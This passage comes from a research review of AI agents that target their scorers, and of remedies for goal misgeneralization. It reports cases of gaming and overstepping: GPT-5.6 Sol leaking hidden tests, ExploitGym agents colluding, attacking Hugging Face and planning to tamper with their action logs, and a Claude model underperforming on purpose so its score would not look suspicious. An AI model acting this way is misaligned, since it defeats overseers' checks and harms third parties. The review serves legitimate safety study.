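An agent that pursued the intended task would keep doing it in all three cases. The predictions depend on what the agent believes, so if someone secretly changed the scorer, neither kind of agent would behave differently until it received new evidence or more training.

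### Three time horizons for one model

In June, METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, published its attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the model family described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A model with a time horizon of 10 hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about 10 hours.

METR counted a run as cheating if the model improved its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating runs.

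| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They all depend on detecting the cheating, and the highest is far beyond the range in which the task suite is reliable. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for the middle figure extends to more than five years of full-time work. The standard method has a different weakness, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

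METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so Sol's rate is not fixed. To judge Sol's capabilities, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

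Sol's two methods of cheating both gave it access to information meant for scoring, but otherwise had little in common. This is slightly more consistent with an agent that targets the scorer than with one that repeats a fixed trick. But Sol could also have learned a broad habit of looking for hidden tests and answers because doing so was rewarded in many training environments. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing Sol's behaviour when it believed hidden tests would decide its score with its behaviour when it believed they would not, and METR's post reports no such comparison.

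### The Hugging Face incident

The following month, agents in an OpenAI evaluation acted on a mistaken belief about their scorer. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can exploit a specified software vulnerability and retrieve a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

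For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks. According to METR, submitting those flags would have earned a perfect score.

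The agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not implemented that check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people.

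This is fairly good evidence that beliefs about the scorer guided the agents. A habit of submitting any flag that matched would have succeeded, while the agents' more elaborate plans mostly failed. Their false belief came from something they had read, not from a feature that had accompanied reward in training. An agent can therefore target the scorer with a wrong model of it and not be causally confused in the sense used so far. The evidence would be stronger if some agents had known there was no check and had submitted their flags immediately.

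### Why the agents attacked

METR judged that the attack seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would contain clues. To examine motives, METR had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could receive several labels, and these were the four most common:

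| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |

When the labelling agent had to choose one main motive for each agent, it labelled about 60% as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR's staff did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to distinguish.

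OpenAI's own technical report has a different emphasis, stating that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Both motives were common, so the two accounts are closer than they sound. METR published figures to support its ranking, whereas OpenAI's report gives no comparable count of motives. The ranking matters less for choosing between the two explanations than it may seem, though, because an agent that targets the scorer could also use a stolen solution.

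Some behaviour does not easily fit either explanation. Agents sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, and many shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward in the current episode, and argues that other, similar motivations are at least as plausible. An agent that gives up its own task for the group does not match the classic description. This may be partly because some of these agents believed the scorer would reject them anyway, since they had already seen a flag they were not supposed to have. One reasoned that its own utility was perhaps "already near zero".

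OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes the unofficial cooperation began as a generalization from that training. If so, the agents learned to cooperate where it was useful and kept doing so where OpenAI did not want it, which resembles goal misgeneralization. A single incident could therefore combine a habit carried over from training with deliberate targeting of the scorer.

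### Cheating that training had rewarded

The agreed scope of METR's investigation did not include how the agents' behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on this comes from OpenAI. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library using only the library's responses to test inputs. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent gained unauthorised access, changed the time and was also rewarded.

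Unlike in the experiments where the training reward was correct, the reward in these cases was misspecified, since agents received it for results they obtained in ways OpenAI did not intend. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions recorded in past training runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe out-of-bounds infrastructure both became more common over the runs that contributed to the incident.

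The increase is consistent with both explanations. Rewarding a successful cheat could strengthen the specific actions behind it, a general habit of searching the surroundings for shortcuts, or a policy of working out what the scorer accepts. OpenAI was able to review its past runs, but its report does not compare them with a run in which the same cheats were not rewarded. Without that comparison, it is also hard to separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the models becoming more capable.

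Trouble was more likely when tasks were impossible or runs were long. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work.

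An agent with more time has more opportunities to find a way to cheat, even if it never plans more than a few steps ahead. This effect is different from that of a long planning horizon. Neither report measured how much weight the agents gave to distant rewards.

### Stated reasoning

Much of the evidence for the second explanation is what the agents wrote before acting. In the transcripts that METR checked for this, agents often acknowledged that their own or other agents' behaviour was unintended, and METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

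If agents could state what the designer wanted and still did something else, they had probably not mistaken a correlate for the designer's goal. The CoinRun experiments could not provide this evidence because their agents did not produce text. The evidence does not show what caused the behaviour, however, since a model could describe the task correctly while a habit from training determined what it did next.

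Stated reasoning is also incomplete. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned explicitly about the scorer in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contain such an action without the corresponding reasoning. Even when a model writes about the scorer, its reasoning often does not lead clearly to its final action.

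System cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, contain some evidence from inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite several findings from Anthropic's:

- For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.
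- For Claude Fable 5, internal activity distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from those that were harder, and the distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, behaviour changed and training reward fell.
- A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

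The Fable 5 result is the most informative of these because it comes from an intervention. It suggests that the model's representation of the grader affected its behaviour, although the intervention could also have lowered reward by disrupting the model more generally. The Mythos case fits an agent that anticipates a checker, since a habit of maximising the score would have favoured the perfect solution, but it is only one case. The blog version by Højmark and colleagues describes the Opus and Fable results as evidence of grader awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

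One reason to trust the agents' written reasoning in the Hugging Face incident is that they sometimes assumed the scorer would not read it, so they had little reason to disguise it. METR thinks this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' written reasoning. But METR's analysis is less reliable than the transcripts themselves, because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material in about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Sol made errors, tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and had taken part in the incident. METR could not rule out that Sol had misrepresented some of what it read.

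### Changing what a model believes about its scorer

A more direct approach is to change the model's belief about the scorer, most obviously through the prompt, and see whether its behaviour changes to match. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late version of o3 reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. This matches the prediction for a visibly wrong scorer, though the researchers chose the example by hand. Prompts can also understate the scorer's influence if the model suspects a test. When GPT-5.5 faced a similar conflict, it treated it as a test and did what the user wanted.

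Højmark and colleagues used further training to change a model's beliefs about what its scorer rewards and what another authority prefers. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the scorer rewards one thing and the other authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on versions with the preferences swapped. The documents describe what each authority wants but not how AI models respond, so the model cannot just imitate behaviour described in them.

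The second authority is necessary because of an earlier failure. When the documents described only one authority, models inferred that the others shared its preference. A model that started to write code in the scorer's preferred style might therefore have been trying to please the user. With the two in conflict, the measure is

gap = R(scorer prefers f, other prefers not-f) − R(scorer prefers not-f, other prefers f),

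where R is how often the model's output has feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the scorer. For many comparisons, the researchers replace each rate p with its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a rate that is already close to 0 or 1 has little room to move.

On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whether each of three models had been trained to please the user, the scorer or OpenAI's leadership. In tests on models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards, the average gap in favour of the scorer was 86 percentage points for one based on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. One based on Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which agreed with Redwood's view that it had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

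The main results come from a training run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the scorer over other authorities on neutral matters such as single or double quotation marks, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. Their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

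| Version of o3 | Broke promise when documents said the scorer rewards completion | Broke promise when documents said the scorer rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The 9% is perhaps the more informative figure for the late version, because the documents in that condition also said that OpenAI's leadership preferred task completion, so the model kept its promises against its developer's stated wishes. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought the scorer rewarded.

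A fixed habit cannot easily explain these results, because the task was the same in both conditions and only the documents differed. The results are strong evidence that beliefs about the scorer influenced how the late version of o3 behaved on these tasks. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an unnoticed difference that made the documents about the scorer more persuasive than those about other authorities.

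A small gap would be much harder to interpret. The model might be following the user's wishes, repeating a habit, or failing to recall the documents, as the researchers found in some environments. The method can detect an agent that targets the scorer, but not one that has mistaken a correlate for the goal. Because it never removes the scorer, it also cannot distinguish a model that values the scorer's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it only while the scorer has power over it, as in the deceptive alignment that Ngo and colleagues describe.

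These results also don't settle what drove the agents in July. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the attack, and METR could not query it. GPT-5.6 Sol still exists, so OpenAI could train two copies of it on documents that differ only in whether they describe ExploitGym's scorer as checking how an agent obtained its flag. If Sol targets the scorer, the copy trained on documents describing no check should submit any flag it can work out, while the other should keep looking for a way to get past the check. If Sol probes its surroundings out of habit, both copies should keep probing.

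## Trials of methods meant to prevent the failure

Trying a remedy can also test an explanation of the failure. If an agent relies on a spurious feature because training never separates that feature from the goal, separating them should remove the failure. The failure largely disappeared when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels. A remedy that changes several things at once provides weaker evidence, because any of them could have caused the improvement.

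### Withholding the spurious inputs

The most direct remedy is to keep the spurious feature away from the agent. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright and gets 1 point per step, up to 500. Four inputs describe the motion of the cart and pole. The researchers added eight more that signalled the best action during training but contained only noise in the test. A standard PPO agent received all 12 inputs, and an agent called CausalPPO received only the original four.

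| Version of the task | Standard agent, training / test | CausalPPO, training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pole | 416 / 15 | 500 / 500 |
| Pole twice as long | 460 / 23 | 487 / 487 |
| Pole three times as heavy | 490 / 14 | 346 / 347 |

CausalPPO scored nearly the same in training and test because it is designed never to receive the noise. The standard agent's collapse is more informative, because that agent had the same four useful inputs and so the other eight must have caused it. Some of the damage may have come from the noise itself rather than the loss of the signal. Holding the eight inputs constant in the test would help separate the two effects.

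CausalPPO scored 144 points lower than the standard agent in training conditions with the heavy pole. Giving up a shortcut can therefore lower an agent's score while the shortcut still works.

The researchers specified which of CausalPPO's inputs were causal, so the trial does not show that an algorithm could discover them. Withholding a feature is also impractical when the agent needs it for something else. In the Frozen T-Maze, location is a misleading cue to which goal is correct, but the agent still has to track where it is.

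### Choosing between two rewards in CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues tried to determine which reward the agent should pursue, without changing its inputs. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) starts with an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. The agent then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward, and saves images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compares these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produces two candidate reward functions. In this experiment, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end of the level and the other rewarded getting the coin.

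An agent can then maximise the average of the two candidate reward functions, or a person can look at a high-scoring image for each and pick the right function. After the coin function was chosen, the agent trained on it for 100,000 steps in the new kind of level. Armstrong and colleagues then tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that only moves or jumps to the right | 55.50% |
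| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The result supports the view that CoinRun agents fail because the training reward is consistent with two goals. One choice between two images, or one bit of information, was enough to decide between them. But the ACE agent also practised in levels with randomly placed coins, which the standard agent never saw, and this could explain part of its lead. The 6.3-point gap between the two ACE agents is better evidence that the choice helped, if both had the same practice.

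Averaging candidate rewards is a compromise that doesn't require a human to choose between them. For the delivery robot, an equal average of a reward for parcels and a reward for lit lamps is the earlier mixture with α = 0.5. At the trip cost assumed there, the robot still delivers, but it also presses the switch whenever doing so adds no trip cost. Averaging therefore keeps some weight on the right goal but leaves an incentive to pursue the wrong one.

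ACE needs unlabelled images from situations in which the candidate goals require different behaviour, and it needs the right goal to be among the candidates. Neither is guaranteed in a task whose future conditions nobody can sample. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how much its design relied on knowledge of CoinRun.

### Feedback from a language model

A language model might replace the person. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried this in the cheese maze in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. They trained different agents with the cheese placed in upper-right regions of size 1 to 10. Two thirds of the way through training, they paused, gave 300 of the agent's runs to GPT-4 Turbo and asked how the agent's behaviour might fail in other settings. GPT-4 Turbo identified the confusion between the cheese and its location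 in 80% of queries.

The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of these runs. They showed it each pair in both orders because it tended to pick whichever run came second. For the last third of training, they returned the agent to the original mazes and replaced the original reward with a reward model trained on these comparisons.

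This raised the average test reward for seven of the ten region sizes, most for size 4, and made no difference for the other three. Every agent still earned the maximum reward in training. When the researchers gave the new reward and the original one equal weight, the benefit disappeared for regions smaller than 4.

The remedy succeeds elsewhere but fails for a region of size 1, as the theory predicts. The cheese is always in the corner in these original mazes, so better feedback cannot distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner.

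The improvements for larger regions are harder to attribute because the learned reward may differ from the original in many ways, including how often it gives the agent any reward. One control would be to train a reward model only on comparisons from the original mazes. If that helped as much, the mazes with the cheese elsewhere would not be the reason for the improvement.

GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77 of 100 cases, where guessing would give 50%. It could solve only 10% of the mazes, so a model may be useful as a judge even if it can rarely do the task itself.

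Nait El Barj and Sautory assume that the true reward is unavailable in the altered mazes. If it is available, training directly in those mazes is simpler. A designer can then also choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best achievable return. Ordinary training minimises average loss, while minimax-regret training minimises the highest regret on any level. Suppose that the coin is in an unusual place in one CoinRun level in 1,000, and an agent that runs right gets nothing there instead of 10. Its average regret is only 0.01, but its maximum regret is 10, so a procedure that selects high-regret levels would keep training the agent on the unusual ones.

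This procedure requires a level generator that can produce the exceptions and a good estimate of the best achievable return. It also works only if following the spurious feature reduces reward. A model that searches the web unnecessarily but still answers correctly has no regret under a reward for correct answers, so the procedure would not correct the unnecessary searches.

### Three ways to repair a reward model

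Counterfactual data augmentation applies the idea of moving the coin to preference data by adding comparisons in which a spurious feature does not predict which response is better. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, describe two versions. RRM adds examples that counter reliance on features such as length, including pairs labelled as ties. CROME generates examples by changing attributes that should matter, to strengthen their influence on the score.

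Lu and colleagues' own method, CARP, starts from the idea that a good answer usually reveals what the question was, whereas padding and flattery could accompany any question. A network called the decoder learns to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. It trains on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, so that style varies while the prompt stays the same. Write s for the decoder's squared error, which is low when the response fits the prompt. CARP then trains the reward model with the usual logistic formula, but in place of the difference in scores it uses

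r(preferred) − r(rejected) + k · [s(preferred) − s(rejected)].

The reward that best fits the data is then the ordinary reward minus k·s, so a response loses reward if the decoder cannot connect it to its prompt.

In 87.7% of 300 pairs, the decoder's error was lower for the original response than for a longer or more flattering rewrite. But its error was lower for preferred responses than for rejected ones only 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. The decoder therefore measures something about relevance and style, but very little about whether an answer is good.

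Lu and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Model and test | Standard | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, all pairs | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.5 |
| 2 billion parameters, safety pairs | 83.2 | 68.9 | 79.1 |
| 9 billion parameters, all pairs | 83.2 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
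| 9 billion parameters, safety pairs | 89.7 | 81.0 | 88.2 |

Both remedies improved overall accuracy but reduced accuracy on safety. CARP did so because it treats a refusal to answer a harmful request as irrelevant. Lu and colleagues had already switched off the correction for the most extreme cases, about 7% of the training data. They adapted RRM because its standard formula does not allow for ties, so the original method might do better.

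A more direct test used rewrites of the same answers. The standard 9-billion-parameter model favoured one length over the other in about three quarters of pairs, while the CARP model split almost evenly. When both versions were long but only one stayed on topic, the standard model chose the relevant one half the time and the CARP model chose it 64% of the time.

The third method is CausalRM, from Yang and colleagues' *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. It divides the language model's internal representation of a response into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512 numbers. The reward depends only on the causal part. A second network learns to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the representation to make that prediction fail. Other terms in the objective limit how much information each part can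 hold and require the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

The method separates what predicts preference from what does not, which doesn't justify the labels "causal" and "non-causal". If length predicts preference in the training data, then making the non-causal part useless for predicting preferences pushes length out of it, possibly into the part that determines the reward. By the same standard, the lamp in the delivery records would count as causal.

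CausalRM nevertheless resisted the planted phrase "Sure, here is the response:" better than the alternatives. It was 70.6% accurate on the modified test, compared with 59.2% for a standard reward model. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the representation without dividing it, reached 66.8%, so compression alone achieved about two thirds of the improvement. It is unclear why compression should discard a phrase that predicted the training labels so well. The trial is therefore better evidence that the method works than that the causal explanation for it is correct.

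CausalRM has the practical advantage of not needing the spurious feature to be named beforehand. On correct maths solutions, its average score varied less with length than the scores of two methods that were given length as the feature to control for. The standard deviation across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.09 and 0.12.

### Repaired reward models under optimisation

All these tests use existing responses. Yang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO on four reward models for maths. The table gives averages over five sets of problems from sources outside the training data. GoalRM also reshapes the internal representation, to reflect progress towards a goal.

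| Reward model | Accuracy of reward model on recorded pairs | Correct final answers after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

Before PPO, the policy answered 80.0% correctly. InfoRM and GoalRM were almost equally accurate on recorded pairs, but the policies trained with them differed by nearly 39 points. The recorded solutions came from a different language model, so the accuracy test did not cover what the policy would learn to write.

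The policy trained on InfoRM increasingly stopped before giving its final answer in the required format. The share of correct answers fell even though predicted reward did not. The reward models other than CausalRM tended to score long correct solutions lower, and Yang and colleagues think this may have contributed to the failure. InfoRM had resisted the planted phrase, a spurious feature in dialogue, better than the standard model did, but this did not protect it against a different flaw in maths.

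CausalRM's policy scored 6.5 points higher than the standard policy, but only 1.1 points higher than GoalRM's. In dialogue, the researchers used another language model, Qwen3-Max, to compare responses. On prompts like those in training, CausalRM's policy won 54.8% of comparisons with the standard policy, lost 12.1% and tied the rest. Qwen3-Max could share some of the biases that the method is meant to remove, so the maths results are better evidence because the problems have known answers. Training on eight GPUs took about 6.5 hours for the maths reward model and 26 hours for the policy.

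CARP's advantage also shrank after optimisation, from 3.6 points on RewardBench to 1.6 points in length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4. Lu and colleagues used the larger reward models to pick the best of eight candidate answers. The win rate rose from 48.3% with the standard model to 49.9% with CARP, and the average answer became 3% shorter. Choosing among eight answers is a mild form of optimisation, far less likely than PPO to find responses that the reward model badly misjudges.

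### Penalising unneeded tool calls

Each of these repairs changes a single score for a whole response. An agent that takes many steps can earn the full score while taking steps it did not need. In *Spurious Tool Use*, by a different research team, Yang and colleagues addressed this with a separate penalty for each unneeded tool call:

total reward = reward for the answer − 0.5 × number of calls judged unnecessary.

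The judge was GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model. It received the question, the type of tool and the tool's input, and was told to label a tool necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it. The table shows how much each misleading cue raised the search rate on maths questions, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K problems that carried the cue.

| Cue | Rise in searches on DeepMath, before / after the penalty | Rise in searches on GSM8K, before / after | Accuracy on GSM8K, before / after |
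|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 19.9 / 0.0 points | 39.2 / 0.0 points | 83.0% / 92.8% |
| "Reference" tag | 7.7 / 0.2 points | 20.1 / 0.1 points | 86.4% / 92.0% |
| Instruction about answer tags | 21.7 / 0.0 points | 9.5 / 0.3 points | 81.6% / 91.8% |

The penalty removed the unneeded searches, but it may not have removed the confusion behind them. In training, only factual questions carried a cue, so the judge never penalised a search on a maths question with a cue, which is the mistake the test measures. Even without the penalty, the trained models searched on fewer than 3% of DeepMath questions that had no cue, so there were few unneeded maths searches to penalise. Many of the penalties may therefore have fallen on searches for factual questions.

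The penalty may have taught the model to consider what a question required, or to search less overall. The published results for the penalty cover only maths, where never searching is a good policy. Testing the model on factual questions would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that had stopped searching would do badly on them.

The judge's mistakes could produce that outcome. Training without the penalty raised accuracy on factual questions by about 30 points. If all of this gain came from making one search per question, a search adds 0.3 to the expected reward. The penalty subtracts an average of 0.5e per search if the judge wrongly rejects a fraction e of useful searches. Searching therefore lowers the expected reward when e exceeds 0.6, or 0.3 if the model needs two searches. Yang and colleagues do not report the judge's accuracy, and they ran each condition with one random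 seed. The method also needs an extra language model call for every tool call during training.

### Replaying individual decisions

Another way to evaluate a step is to find out what would have happened without it. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching, reading and checking passages. Its method, PCCC-RL, returns to a saved point in an episode, restores the state of the tools, and runs both the agent's chosen action and an alternative. The same fixed policy then finishes both versions. The difference D between the two final scores is a noisy measurement of how much the choice mattered.

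Replaying every decision would be expensive, so a predictor first estimates the difference as d. The method replays each decision with a known probability q and assigns it the credit

d + (D − d)/q if it replays the decision, and d otherwise.

For example, let d = 0.1 and q = 0.2, and suppose that the true difference is 1. The credit is 4.6 in the fifth of cases with a replay and 0.1 in the rest, which averages to 1. The average is correct even when the predictor is wrong, but the corrections are occasionally very large. The alternative action must depend only on what came before the decision. If it depended on the action the agent chose, the comparison could push training in the wrong direction.

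Meng and colleagues trained agents with eight random seeds on two sets of questions that require combining several passages. An agent's final score is 1 only if its answer is correct and it cites all the required evidence.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final result only | 51.8% | 31.0% |
| Same access to replays, without the correction | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| C3, an earlier method that also compares alternative continuations | 55.8% | 35.9% |
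| PCCC-RL | 56.7% | 36.8% |

PCCC-RL outperformed the method with the same access to replays, which suggests that the correction matters, but a stricter test was inconclusive. When two methods made a single update from identical records, PCCC-RL's advantage was 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, and both 95% intervals included zero. The full advantage may take many updates to build up.

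PCCC-RL used about twice as much computation as training on final results alone, for the same amount of ordinary training experience. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the verifier's labels, success on MuSiQue fell to 30.2%, almost the same as without the correction. The agent also needs an environment that can be restored exactly, which rules out many live services and irreversible actions.

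Meng and colleagues did not plant a spurious cue, so their main results do not test causal confusion directly. Their counterfactual evaluation comes closer, because they edited the evidence so that the original answer no longer followed, for example by deleting the passage that gave a person's birthplace. The agent responded correctly to 69.4% of these changes with the correction and 63.8% without it. The correction therefore makes it somewhat more likely that the agent bases its answers on the evidence, but the agent still fails in nearly a third of cases.

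Replays would probably not have prevented the search shortcut. They measure an action's credit by experiment, whereas the advantage function that weakened policy confounding in small grids only estimates it. However, both methods compare actions in a situation without changing its features. Searching did help on the factual questions with a cue, so a replay would correctly give it positive credit. The cue would still coincide with useful searches in training, and the agent could still learn to search whenever the cue appeared. Breaking that link requires changing where the cue appears, for example by adding it to some maths questions.

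### Short horizons with an overseer's approval

The last remedy, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), shortens the horizon over which training optimises. The agent learns to maximise only the reward for its next step. An overseer sets that reward by approving or disapproving of the step after considering its long-term consequences.

Marklund and colleagues' three-state example shows why this could work. Suppose the overseer's approval of a step equals the value of the state it leads to. A long-horizon planner given this reward keeps standing at the customer's door. But a robot that considers only the next step leaves the depot, because the door scores higher, and then hands over the parcel, because that scores higher still.

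Approving single steps removes the incentive to set up a situation now in order to collect undeserved reward later. It also limits how far errors in a world model can build up, as the safe-horizon theorem would suggest. But it does not correct a spurious feature in the approval itself. An overseer who is more impressed by a lit lamp than by an attempted delivery will still train the robot to press the switch.

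An agent trained on approval of each step depends on its overseer's foresight. Suppose a better delivery route begins at a gate that the overseer wrongly believes is locked and therefore rates below the depot. An agent trained on deliveries over a long horizon could discover by trial that the gate opens, but one trained on approval would have no reason to approach it and would keep using the slower route until the overseer learned about the gate some other way. The loss in performance is likely to be greatest in tasks where the agent could find strategies that its overseer does not understand. In those tasks, an overseer would also find it hardest to notice that a long-horizon agent was exploiting a flaw in its reward.
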